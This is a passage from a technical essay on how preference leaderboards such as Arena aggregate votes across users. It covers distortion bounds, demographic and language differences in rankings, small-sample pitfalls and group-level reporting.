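$$D = \frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many answers to choose from. Maximal lotteries achieve exactly this. The Borda count, and so a Bradley–Terry ranking, has a worse guarantee whenever there are at least three answers, but its distortion never exceeds $D^2$.

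| $\beta$ | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Unavoidable distortion, $D$ | Upper limit for Bradley–Terry, $D^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 | 4.30 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.00 | 25.00 |

More reliable voting makes it harder to tell how much better one answer is than another. Very reliable voters choose the better answer almost every time, whether it is slightly better or far better, so the tallies look much the same in both cases. Less reliable voters split more evenly when the answers are close, so their tallies give some sense of the difference.

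Suppose $\beta$ is 4, and 9.4% of users value answer A at 1 and all the other answers at 0. The remaining 90.6% value A at 0 and each of the others at 0.05. The small group votes for A 98% of the time and the large group votes for it 45% of the time, so A wins half of its battles. The other answers also tie with one another, so every answer has the same win rate, even though A's average benefit is 0.094, about twice the 0.045 that each of the others provides.

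Gölz and colleagues apply these results to Arena, whose top-ranked model could in theory give users much less average benefit than one ranked below it. These worst-case results don't show how much benefit Arena's ranking actually loses. The researchers also warn that the ranking can depend heavily on which models are compared with each other, and that Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often. Arena weights the battles, which should reduce the effect of these uneven comparisons.

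### The price of the alternatives

Methods that look for patterns in each person's preferences need more votes per person. Halpern and colleagues report that two votes from each person can be enough to tell indifference from strong opposing preferences, under certain assumptions about how people's preferences are structured.

The committee method requires considerably more comparisons from each user. The number grows roughly in proportion to $k$, and rises further if the builder wants a more precise result. Even checking whether someone prefers an excluded model to everything in the top ten takes about ten comparisons: nine to find the person's favorite among the ten, and one to compare that favorite with the excluded model. People willing to make that many comparisons are probably even less typical than Arena's usual voters. The method also assumes that each user ranks the models the same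 way for every prompt, which is unlikely for someone who uses one model for legal questions and another for recipes.

Robust lotteries can work with a single vote from each person, but they protect only the groups the builder names in advance. In the split population, if the builder knows who belongs to the 60% and who to the 40%, full protection gives a and f half the weight each. If the builder groups users by language instead, and every language has the same 60–40 split, a still gets all the weight. Arena's public data identify voters by little more than the language of their prompts.

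Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) prove in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that a system can achieve the best possible distortion guarantee for many overlapping groups at once, with one vote per user. Adding more groups raises the number of votes needed only slightly. But the accuracy for each group depends on how many of its own members vote, so reaching the same accuracy for a group that makes up 2% of users as for the whole population takes about 50 times as many voters overall.

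Their system also serves different models or answers to different people, which a public ranking can't do. They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one vote per person. They compared six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age, gender and coffee expertise. In the worst-off group, average distortion, where lower is better, was 1.08 with their method, 1.12 with coffees served at random and 1.28 with a single lottery fitted to everyone's votes. Compared with random serving, the single lottery raised the average benefit across the population but lowered it for several groups.

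The results of these methods are also harder to interpret than a ranked list. A company that wants to buy one model learns little from a lottery that divides its weight among four. In a locally stable ranking, the model in second place may be there because it suits people who dislike the first, so a reader who likes the first should perhaps skip the second. A pooled ranking is simpler to interpret because models higher up win more votes on average.

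A leaderboard could keep its pooled ranking and check it for local stability with a small panel. Testing one excluded model against the top three would take only three comparisons per panelist: two to find their favorite of the three, and one between that favorite and the excluded model. With 400 panelists, the standard error would be about 2.4 percentage points, small enough to distinguish the split population's 40% from the one-third limit. If panelists' preferences varied with the task, they would have to judge each model on several prompts, which would multiply the number of comparisons.

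## What has been measured about users outside the majority

A pooled ranking does little harm if most users would rank the models in roughly the same order. It does much more harm if users are split as in the earlier example, where 40% of people like the top three models least. Researchers have looked for such divisions by age, ethnicity, politics and language, and among individual voters. They have found some, but several of the most striking figures would look much the same even if everybody had identical tastes.

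### Why two groups can rank models differently

Two groups may rank models differently because they like different answers or because they ask different questions. Suppose model A wins 60% of its battles on health questions and 45% on coding questions, whoever is voting. If older users ask about health 80% of the time and coding 20% of the time, A wins 57% of its battles among them. If younger users ask about them in the reverse proportions, A wins 48%. The two groups' results differ even though they have the same taste in answers.

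A model may also be worse in some languages than in others. Thai speakers will vote against a model that writes clumsy Thai, even if they want the same things from it as English speakers do.

The remedy depends on the cause. Better training in Thai would fix clumsy answers in Thai, and separate rankings for health and coding would help users of any age choose a model. Neither remedy will help if people want different answers to the same question, and a model that gives everyone the same answer will disappoint some of them.

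### Age, ethnicity and politics

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a study in which 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom compared 28 models. All three researchers work for Prolific, which sells participant recruitment to researchers and so stands to gain if people conclude that recruited samples give better results than volunteers on an open website.

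Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models at once for at least three turns, then picked an overall winner or declared a tie. The researchers recruited people from 22 groups, or strata: three age brackets and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the United States and five in the United Kingdom. Each stratum supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons.

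Everyone belongs to several of these groups, so the researchers used a hierarchical model, an extension of Bradley–Terry that estimates all the groups' preferences together. It gives each AI model a baseline strength $\theta$ and a small adjustment for each age bracket, ethnic group and political affiliation. For a particular person, model A's advantage over model B is

$$\eta = (\theta_A - \theta_B) + \frac{\Delta u_A - \Delta u_B}{\sqrt{3}}$$

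where $\Delta u$ is the sum of the three adjustments that apply to that person. The chance that the person chooses A is

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu}$$

where $\nu$ reflects how readily people declare ties. Suppose A and B are equally strong overall and evenly matched models tie 10% of the time. If A's adjustments for a young Labour supporter add up to 0.3 more than B's, that person will choose A about 53% of the time and B about 37% of the time.

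The hierarchical model also estimates how much each trait matters. If age brackets barely differ, it pulls all the age adjustments toward zero, which limits the effect of a few odd votes in one group. The researchers then weighted the groups by their share of the population in census data. The overall score therefore represents the two countries better than an unweighted score would, but it is still an average, so a group that makes up 4% of the population gets 4% of the influence regardless of how many of its members Prolific recruited.

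Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in the United Kingdom.

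Two unrelated rankings of 28 models would differ by about nine places on average, so the age groups' rankings, which differ by an average of 2.8 places, are still largely similar. Some of that difference must be chance, because many of the lower-ranked models have scores too close to tell apart, and a tiny change in score can move one of them several places. The researchers could have measured the effect of chance by dividing participants into random groups of the same sizes and calculating the average shift again, but they do not report doing so. Chance also affects the rankings by ethnicity and politics, so it does not easily explain why the shift by age is about twice as large.

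Age groups may have disagreed because they asked different questions. Participants chose their own topics, and people of different ages use chatbots for different things. In the survey *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), older users were less likely than younger ones to use chatbots for planning or emotional support. *HUMAINE* (2025), Prolific's first account of the project, leaves the interaction between topics and demographics for later study. It also reports that the demographic gaps were not large enough to fundamentally change the top of the ranking. It found more disagreement between ethnic groups than between political ones, while the later paper found the reverse. It is therefore uncertain which of those two traits divides users more, but age divided them most in both papers.

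Older participants declared ties 12.5% of the time, compared with 9.7% for the youngest bracket. Petrova and her coauthors call this indecisiveness. But Tang and colleagues found that Arena users declare more ties on easy questions, so older participants may have asked easier questions.

The hierarchical model is also limited because it adds the effects of age, ethnicity and politics together, so it assumes that being over 55 changes the preferences of a Conservative and a Green voter in the same way. When the researchers tested this assumption on tie rates, combinations of traits accounted for between 7% and 50% of the variation, depending on the country and the pair of traits. The highest figure was for politics and ethnicity in the United Kingdom, where some combinations had very few observations, such as 26 for Black supporters of Reform UK. The model could easily miss distinctive tastes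 in a small group with one of these combinations of traits.

HUMAINE also did not compare people by gender or education. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that gender, education and cultural region most consistently predicted what people said they wanted, while age mattered only occasionally. Men were less likely than others to ask for friendliness, politeness or creativity. The two studies do not contradict each other, because what people ask for in a survey may differ from what they vote for. However, other divisions may matter more than age.

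### When everyone judges the same answers

Researchers can isolate differences in taste by showing everyone the same prompts and answers. Ali, Zhao and colleagues did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), where 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated answers from one set of 1,761 prompt–answer pairs about gender. They used a statistical model to estimate the effect of each trait while holding the others constant. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Ratings of emotional awareness were 44% higher among Black participants than White participants, and 27% higher among conservatives than liberals.

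Differences in topic cannot explain these gaps. But the participants scored answers one at a time, and a group that gives every answer a higher score may still rank them in the same order. The answers also came from a small model without safety training, so they were probably more offensive than those most chatbot users see.

Members of the same group also disagreed widely. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement about toxicity was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 within the political and ethnic groups. Knowing someone's gender or politics would therefore do little to help a developer predict how that person will judge a particular answer.

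*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found a similar spread within countries. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four answers. For most prompts, two of the answers contrasted either traditional with secular values or security with self-expression. A third was balanced, and the fourth was a model's ordinary reply. Professional translators put the same answers into each language, so a model's weakness in a language such as Hindi could not affect the result.

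In all five countries, people's average choices centered on the balanced answers but spread widely in every direction. The researchers had written the answers to differ in values, which made such differences easy to see. Chance also widened the spread, because the design gave each person only about seven choices on each of the two value scales, which run from 0 to 1. If everyone had picked among the three prepared answers at random, about 95% of people would still have scored between 0.2 and 0.8. The study establishes that people choose differently when the answers express different values, but the spread exaggerates how much their stable preferences differ.

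The same study points to a bias in the opposite direction. Ordinary preference sets can record a disagreement only if the models' answers differ on the point in dispute. For example, a user who wants a religious reply to a message about grief cannot vote for one if both models give secular replies. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included an answer with traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged across models. The English answers of the 21 models tested matched only 41% of participants' value scores.

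Smaller studies give mixed results. *Your Mileage May Vary* (Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025) found that the answers people preferred to personal dilemmas were related to their demographic background and empathy. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) found that location, language and experience had no statistically significant effect on whether people preferred an answer that had been made safer, but it had only 57 participants, too few to rule out differences of the size that Ali and colleagues found.

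### Votes that cancel each other

In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) compared Arena users' votes across languages. They analysed 89,193 votes with a winner and 19,375 ties, covering 52 models and 116 languages. They fitted one ranking to all the votes and another 388 to groups of votes that shared a language, language family, type of task or a combination of these. They conclude that the pooled ranking is largely misleading because it mixes groups that are internally consistent but conflict with one another.

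The paper's first piece of evidence is the share of votes that cancel out. A vote for model A over model B cancels a vote for B over A. The paper gives this share as nearly two-thirds in the abstract and 72.28% in the introduction, without explaining the difference. The introduction defines its figure, but neither figure shows whether the opposing votes come from different groups of users.

Suppose 100 people compare A with B, and 60 choose A. Each of the 40 votes for B cancels one for A, so 80 of the 100 votes cancel. In general, if a share $p$ of the votes goes to the more popular model, the share that cancels is

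$$2(1 - p)$$

The share of votes that cancel is the same whether 40% of people always prefer B or every person picks B four times in ten. If everyone has the same preferences and one model wins 60% of the time, 80% of the votes cancel, which is more than either of the paper's figures. If the better model in every pairing won 64% of the time, which is ordinary for two models about 100 rating points apart, 72% would cancel.

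Moondra and colleagues also argue that the top 50 models on Arena's site are nearly indistinguishable. They calculate that a 50-point gap gives the first model a 53% chance of beating the fiftieth. On Arena's scale, the chance is 57%, which is a modest advantage, but Arena can easily distinguish it from a coin toss with thousands of votes. The scores may be close only because developers have built many good models.

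### Language groups and the danger of small samples

Moondra and colleagues report that votes agree much more within a language than across all languages pooled. They measured agreement by the spread of scores, which is the gap between a ranking's top and bottom models. A wide spread means the ranking predicts winners confidently. In language groups, the spread was up to two orders of magnitude larger than in the pooled ranking.

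Small groups produce wide spreads even when the votes are random. The researchers included every group with at least 50 votes, but 50 votes among 52 models give each model fewer than two battles on average. If a model wins its only battle, a standard Bradley–Terry fit raises its score without limit because it has no defeats. Only votes that form a loop, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, limit the scores. With so few votes, most would fall outside any loop even if every voter had tossed a coin, and the fit would predict nearly all of those votes with near certainty.

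The rankings can also order models that nobody compared. In Italian creative writing, one voter preferred Llama 4 Maverick to GPT-4.1 mini and another preferred OpenAI's o3 to an Amazon model. Nobody compared a model from the first pair with one from the second, but the fit still ranked Llama first, o3 second, the Amazon model third and GPT-4.1 mini last.

Testing each ranking on votes kept out of the fit would have exposed this problem, but Moondra and colleagues scored every group's ranking on the same votes they had used to create it. In two of their charts, language groups had wider spreads than random groups, but they do not give the sizes of the random groups. If the random groups were larger, that alone would have made their spreads narrower. A fair test would use random groups with the same number of votes as the language groups and score both on held-out votes.

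HUMAINE's hierarchical model reduces the risk of this error by pulling estimates for small groups toward the average unless the data strongly support a different value.

### Five rankings for 96% of the votes

Moondra and colleagues propose replacing the single pooled ranking with a portfolio, a small set of rankings chosen so that at least one covers each vote. A ranking covers a vote if it gave the winning model at least a certain chance of winning. At a threshold of 65%, five rankings covered about 96% of the votes, while the pooled ranking covered 21%.

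The measure rewards confidence more than accuracy, so the apparently enormous gap can be misleading. Suppose all voters have the same tastes, and the better model in every pair wins 60% of the time. The correct ranking gives each favorite a 60% chance, so it covers no votes at the 65% threshold. Now suppose a computer generates five random rankings, each giving one model in every pair a near-certain win. Each ranking covers half the votes by chance. All five miss a given vote only one time in 32, so together they cover 97%.

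The researchers' simpler method selected five rankings, which came from votes on Thai prompts, Dutch creativity, Japanese math, Arabic code and Romanian domain knowledge. None came from English, the most common language in the data. A vote in English counts as covered if the Thai ranking predicts it, and the same person's next vote may count because the Arabic coding ranking predicts it. Arena's data do not identify voters, so nobody can check whether any ranking consistently suits the same people. The portfolio's 96% coverage is therefore not evidence that users fall into five groups.

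The researchers also selected portfolios of AI models. Their optimized portfolio of six covered about 39% of the votes, compared with 21% for the top six in the pooled ranking. Most votes contain no information about most models, so the researchers used the 389 rankings to infer what each voter would think of the others. Any errors in the small groups' rankings also affect this result.

Some language differences are probably real. The pooled ranking's top five models moved by an average of 5 to 14 places in the rankings for language families. If a family's ranking were unrelated to the pooled one, a top-five model would move more than 20 places on average, so the family rankings still share much of the pooled order. Grok-4, third overall, came last of 52 among Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hausa, but it was the third-newest model in the data and had little time to collect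 votes in less common languages. Khalaf and colleagues' robust lotteries are better evidence of real differences, because they raised the worst-off group's win rate on held-out votes.

Even a reliable difference between languages would not show that their speakers have different tastes, because the speakers may ask different questions or the model may write worse in some languages. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) avoided the second problem because all 1,500 participants wrote in English. Rankings still differed by region. Among 21 models, a Llama model dropped seven places with participants in Asia, and a Mistral model gained seven with those in Africa. But the researchers found that samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings, so some of these shifts are due to chance.

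Older participants in PRISM asked more about elections and travel, and women and non-binary participants asked more about gender. Kirk and colleagues tried to separate the effect of topic from differences in taste by finding near-identical prompts from different people. For instance, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. People who had asked the same question still preferred different answers, which supports a real difference in taste, at least on subjects chosen for being controversial.

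Who votes and where may matter more than any of these group differences. Magistral Medium finished just below HUMAINE's top two, but the same version came last of 52 in Moondra and colleagues' pooled ranking of Arena votes. The voters, their prompts and the models' settings all differed, so it is unclear which mattered most.

### Individual voters

Grouping users by age and language can hide differences between people in the same group. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) therefore used a public release of 2023 Arena votes on 20 models and ranked the models separately for each of 115 users who had voted at least 25 times. They compared each person's ranking with the ranking from everyone's pooled votes, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated.

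The average correlation was 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores and 0.43 with Elo ratings calculated from the same votes. The researchers conclude that aggregate rankings do not predict most people's preferences.

The users averaged 59 prompts each. Each vote involves two models, so 59 votes spread over 20 models give each model about six battles. After six battles, the standard error of a win rate is about 20 percentage points, so a model that would win half its battles in the long run will often win two or four of the six. A single user's ranking will therefore be badly out of order even if that user agrees with everyone else.

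Suppose all users have identical tastes, and the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. The expected correlation between one person's measured win rates and the true ones is the true spread divided by the measured spread, which includes the noise:

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{10^2 + 20^2}} \approx 0.45$$

This is almost the same figure the researchers found with Elo, even though it assumes no difference in taste. For someone with only 25 votes, the expected correlation falls to about 0.3. If the true win rates were more spread out, with a standard deviation of 15 points, the expected correlation for 59 votes would be 0.6. The 2023 models did vary widely in quality, so the observed 0.43 could partly reflect real differences between users, but it does not show how large they are.

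The two rating methods also cannot both be measuring tastes, since they give different results from the same people's votes. Gârbacea and her coauthors suggest that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences, but it is more likely that the method is unreliable with so few votes. A model that wins its only battle can come first in a person's Bradley–Terry ranking, as in the small language groups. Elo starts every model at the same rating and moves it by at most 32 points per battle, so a model with one win stays near the middle. If the pooled ranking were unrelated to individual tastes, the Elo correlation should also have been close to zero.

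The paper does not control for this noise. Gârbacea and colleagues tested whether the correlations differed from zero, but the relevant comparison is with the correlation that users with identical tastes would produce from the same number of votes. They could have simulated those users by keeping each person's matchups and drawing the winners from the pooled ranking. If the real correlations were lower than the simulated ones, that would be evidence that users' tastes differ.

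They could also have divided each person's votes into two random halves. If a person's halves agreed with each other no better than with other people's votes, the differences between users would be noise. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about advertising in chatbots' answers, includes such a check. It split the items at random 100 times and compared the results from the two halves.

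Differences between people are much harder to measure reliably than averages. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) split survey respondents into random halves and used each half to rank the questions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98 when questions were ranked by their average answer, but only 0.35 when they were ranked by how far ideological groups differed. A survey can therefore have plenty of data for estimating averages but still be too small to show which questions divide people most.

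Gârbacea and colleagues predicted each user's ratings of the models from the topics and writing style of that user's prompts. Their predictions had 35% less error for Elo ratings and 12% less for Bradley–Terry ratings than guessing the average user's ratings, which suggests that individual ratings are not pure noise. But they tested the predictions on only 18 users and chose the design of the prediction model by its performance on those same 18, so the real improvement is probably smaller. Even a real improvement might not show that users disagree about what makes a good answer, because people who ask about code may need different models from people who ask about history.

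### Models tuned to pooled preferences

The evidence so far concerns how people judge existing models. Gârbacea warns that training a model on everyone's pooled preferences makes it serve minority users worse. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it.

Kirk and colleagues used ratings from real people to test how the makeup of a rating panel affects users outside the majority, although they chose among finished models instead of training new ones. From a US sample of about 300, they repeatedly drew panels of 100 people, selected the model each panel rated highest on average, and checked how different groups had rated it. Compared with representative panels, all-White panels tended to pick models that the US sample as a whole rated higher and that non-White participants rated lower. A developer who looked only at the overall average would have preferred the all-White panel.

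No model was the first choice of a majority. US participants who were shown the most popular model and three others chose the most popular one at most 45% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks. Some who chose another model may have disliked the particular answer rather than the model.

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) trained a single reward model on the pooled preferences of 60 simulated raters. One group of raters preferred concise answers, another detailed answers and a third technical ones. The model predicted the best-served group's choices 56% of the time and the other two groups' choices 40% to 41% of the time. Separate reward models raised the accuracy to between 64% and 73%.

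This is weak evidence about minorities. All three groups had 20 members, so the group the researchers call the majority was no larger than the others. The pooled reward model was also right only 46.9% of the time overall, which is worse than tossing a coin, so its results are a poor guide to what a competent developer's pooled model would do.

*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) compares two training methods designed to protect minorities. As the minority's share of the data fell from 20% to 1%, its score on a task based on film reviews fell by 12% with the older method and 6% with the newer one. Even methods designed to protect a small group therefore do worse with less data about it. The comparison does not include ordinary pooled training, so it cannot show how much either method helps.

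In one experiment, Ali and colleagues trained models on real people's ratings to make them less toxic, and compared ways of handling disagreement among the raters. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than using majority votes. Averaging the ratings worked nearly as well, although averaging, like majority voting, leaves only one label per item. The benefit therefore seems to have come from letting dissenting ratings influence the label, not merely from having more data.

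The researchers also trained separate models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings scored about five points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. GPT-4o-mini scored the models in all these experiments. The researchers did not ask women or conservatives whether they preferred the model trained on their own group's ratings, so the results do not show that either group was better served by its own model than by one trained on everyone's ratings.

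## How results are reported by group

Disaggregated reporting means publishing results separately for groups of users, languages or tasks. Developers and leaderboard operators now do this routinely for tasks and languages, but seldom for groups of users. Researchers can compare groups of users only if someone records who the users are.

### From face classifiers to chatbots

Reporting results by group owes much to research on systems that classify people. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph. None of the programs misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but one misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

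Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed a general remedy in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card is a short document, published with a model, that explains what the model is for and how well it performs for different groups, such as people of different ages or skin types. It reports results for each trait separately and in combination with others. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021), Barocas, Guo and colleagues warned that evaluating performance by group is a simple idea but not simple to design. Some design choices change the results, and others affect the people whose data the evaluators use.

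Evaluators can compare a face classifier's error rates across groups because each photograph has a known right answer. On a preference leaderboard, the voters decide what counts as a good answer, so an evaluator who wants to know how well a model suits older users needs votes from older people as well as the kinds of questions they ask.

Developers of large models now publish documents called system cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, breaks down scores on a general-knowledge test by language. It also reports results on BBQ, which tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question mentions people from particular groups. Neither test measures whether speakers of those languages or members of those groups like the model's answers.

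Arena breaks down its text ranking by task, language and difficulty. In November 2025 it added eight occupational categories, including "Legal & Government" and "Medicine & Healthcare". These categories group results by prompt, not by voter, so a tenant's question about a deposit could count as legal. According to its changelog, Arena selects prompts for its Expert ranking by their specificity and depth of reasoning, so a student who pastes in a hard exam question could supply one. However, in a guide to its filters, Arena (2026) describes these prompts as coming from "expert contributors".

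The changelog records only one ranking defined by who voted, and Arena dropped it in March 2026. On the chat service Discord, people could vote on videos that someone else had requested, so Arena also published a ranking based only on the requesters' votes. That ranking became redundant when Arena moved video voting to its own website and let only requesters vote.

Breaking results down by task is still useful, for example to programmers. On November 22, 2026, the software category contained 3,086,586 votes, a third of Arena's text votes. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked tenth overall but fifth in that category, while Claude Fable 5.2 ranked eighth overall but was outside the category's top 15. The tenant can look up the legal ranking, but it won't show which model suits people who prefer careful answers to blunt ones.

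### A leaderboard that users can reweight

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, let users decide which prompts should count. They started with Arena battles that LMArena (2025) had released, which contained 135,634 votes on 53 models. They had GPT-5 mini describe each prompt's topic, grouped the descriptions into 400 narrow topics, and arranged these under 53 broader categories and eight main headings.

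About 30% of the prompts concerned software or AI. More than 1,000 were plain greetings, and voters picked a winner on 79% of those, although the answers often barely differed.

The researchers then compared each category's ranking of the models with the overall ranking. The correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance but only 0.60 for data processing. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. A category's correlation also falls when it has few votes, so a low correlation alone does not prove a real difference. But the broad pattern was fairly stable when the researchers repeated the grouping with different numbers of topics, with 86% agreement on which prompts belonged to the categories that diverged most and least from the overall ranking.

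The votes in a category do not always measure what a reader wants to know, such as how often a model is right. Jung and colleagues had two language models check answers to 2,143 math problems. For 23% of the problems, one answer was right and the other wrong, and voters chose the right one only 74% of the time. Someone choosing a model for a math tutoring service would do better to look at accuracy than at the votes in the math category.

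The team also worried that the politics of the most active voters might determine which models do well on disputed political questions. In 81 battles with a winner, at least one answer took a side. Such answers won 54% of the time against answers that presented several views, which is not reliably different from 50%. The data do not include voters' politics, so the researchers could not check whether left-wing and right-wing voters chose differently.

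Their interactive leaderboard shows the topics as a tree. Users can select the topics they care about, give some double weight, and see the ranking change. They can also open a category to read sample prompts, or click a model's score in a category to see the battles it is based on.

Ten people with experience of developing or evaluating AI tried it in 45-minute sessions. Each had to choose one of ten models for a particular job, such as customer service or tutoring. Several found that broad categories contained topics they didn't need. One, choosing a model to teach math, kept high school and early university topics and removed advanced ones. Another had considered Claude Opus the best model but found that Gemini Pro did better on the selected topics. A third saw that Kimi had won every battle in one math category but ignored the result because there were so few battles.

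These users were unusually well prepared to notice a small sample, and nobody tested whether the models they chose worked better in practice. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that letting users define the categories does not make an evaluation more reliable or fair, since users may have narrow aims or biases. Someone who keeps adjusting the weights can put a favorite model on top. The tool also changes only which prompts count. If a hospital selects health questions, it still gets the opinions of whoever asked Arena about health, few of whom may resemble its patients.

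### How little data each group leaves

Grouping by user requires many more votes than a single ranking does. The smallest groups in Prolific's HUMAINE study supplied about 1,850 comparisons of 28 models. Each comparison involves two models, so if the models appeared equally often, each would have about 132 battles:

$$\frac{2 \times 1{,}850}{28} \approx 132$$

For a model that wins about half its battles, the standard error of the win rate is then

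$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{132}} \approx 0.044$$

or about 4.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 8.5 points either way, which is equivalent to about 60 rating points. The top 15 models on Arena's text leaderboard on November 22 were only 34 points apart, so a group of this size could not put them in order.

Comparing two groups is even harder because both results contain error. The standard error of the difference is about 6.2 points, so a model's win rates in the two groups would have to differ by about 12 points to be distinguishable from chance. A builder would need 2,500 battles per model, which means 35,000 comparisons from every group, to reduce each group's standard error to one point.

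Prolific chose the pairings to get more information from each vote. According to *HUMAINE*, a program tracked the models' results within each group and mostly paired models of similar strength, because those battles are the hardest to predict. This avoids using votes on obvious mismatches, but 1,850 votes are still too few to separate models that are nearly equal.

Arena's language rankings have the same problem. In December 2025, its French ranking was based on 52,096 votes on 178 models. The top model had 179 votes and a margin of error of 47 points, so it could have ranked anywhere from first to 38th, and 27 models could plausibly have been first. In a recent overall ranking, by contrast, the leading models' margins were between three and ten points.

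### Borrowing strength from other groups

Partial pooling makes better use of small samples by combining each group's result with the result for everyone. In a simple version,

$$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{group's result} + (1 - w) \times \text{overall result}, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard error of the group's result, and $\tau$ measures how far groups' true results typically lie from the overall result. The group's own votes get more weight when there are many of them or when groups usually differ a lot.

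Suppose a model wins 50% of its battles overall and 58% of its 132 battles in one group. If $\tau$ is three points, $w$ is 0.32 and the group's estimated win rate is 52.6%. If $\tau$ is six points, the estimate is 55.2%.

HUMAINE's hierarchical model has a separate $\tau$ for age, ethnicity and politics. The starting assumption, before any votes are included, is that each trait makes little difference, on average changing a model's chance of beating an equal rival by only about two percentage points. Enough votes can outweigh this assumption.

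Partial pooling works well when no group is very unusual. Suppose $\tau$ is three points, and a small group would choose one model 70% of the time while everyone else would choose it half the time. If the model has had only 30 battles in that group, the group's pooled estimate will average about 52%. Pooling prevents false alarms about small groups, but it also hides real differences, especially in the smallest groups. A builder should publish the group's raw result and number of battles beside the pooled estimate, so that readers can see how much of the estimate comes from other people's votes.

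### Weighting to the census

Census weighting corrects the overall score when a sample contains too many people from some groups. Suppose half of a panel is over 55, compared with 35% of the population, and a model wins 60% of its head-to-head comparisons among the over-55s and 45% among younger people. Its win rate is 52.5% before weighting and 50.25% after (0.35 × 60 + 0.65 × 45).

Weighting votes by age assumes that the people in the panel have the same tastes as others of their age. A 70-year-old who answers surveys online may be more comfortable with computers than most 70-year-olds, and counting that person's vote more heavily doesn't make it more typical. HUMAINE applies census weights to age, ethnicity and politics, but neither the American nor the British census records which party people support, so the weights for politics need another source.

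Large weights also make a score less precise. If only 50 of 1,000 votes come from people over 55, each must count seven times to represent 35% of the population. The weighted result is then about as precise as one based on 345 equally weighted votes.

A builder must also decide whom the score should represent. A public agency choosing a chatbot for all citizens has good reason to weight the ratings to match the census. A company that wants to satisfy its customers should weight them to match its customer base, which may be much younger than the general population.

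### Choosing the groups

The builder of an evaluation set usually chooses the groups, and can only report on traits that someone recorded. Jung and colleagues let readers choose instead, which helps with tasks but not with traits missing from the data. A builder could ask people from the groups concerned which differences matter to them, and publish the list before collecting votes. Publishing the list first would also make it harder to drop a group because its results were embarrassing.

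Reporting results by one trait at a time can hide differences between groups. Suppose an AI model wins 60% of its battles among young people in cities and old people in the countryside, but 40% among young people in the countryside and old people in cities. If the four groups are the same size, the model wins exactly half its battles among the young, the old, city dwellers and country dwellers. A statistical model like HUMAINE's, which adds up separate effects for each trait, would show no difference between the groups.

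Reporting results for every combination of groups leaves too little data for each one. Three age brackets, four ethnic groups and three political affiliations make 36 combinations. If 10,000 comparisons of 28 models were divided equally among them, each model would appear in about 20 comparisons per combination, and its win rate would have a standard error of 11 percentage points. A builder can afford to recruit enough people for a few important combinations, but not for all of them.

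The more groups a builder reports, the more differences will appear by chance. With 28 models and 22 groups, there are 616 results to test, and a test with the usual 5% error rate would flag about 31 of them even if no group differed from the rest. *HUMAINE* also lists each model's best and worst groups. If a model had the same true win rate in all 22 groups, and each group's result came from a separate sample with a standard error of 4.4 points, the raw results for its best and worst groups would typically be about 17 points apart. Partial pooling shrinks such gaps considerably, which is a good reason to use it here.

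The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 616 tests, a group's result would have to differ from the expected one by about 17 points, instead of 8.5, to count as a finding. Some results are strong enough to pass. In Jung and colleagues' data, the model MiniMax-M1 won 138 of 168 decided math battles, more than eight standard errors above its win rate elsewhere. Its lead in advanced number theory was only 4.2 standard errors. If the researchers tested all 53 models on all 400 fine topics, the corrected threshold would be about 4.7 standard errors, so the number theory result would fail.

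A threshold this strict misses many real differences, especially in small groups. A builder could instead search half the votes for differences, then use the other half to test the few that look most important.

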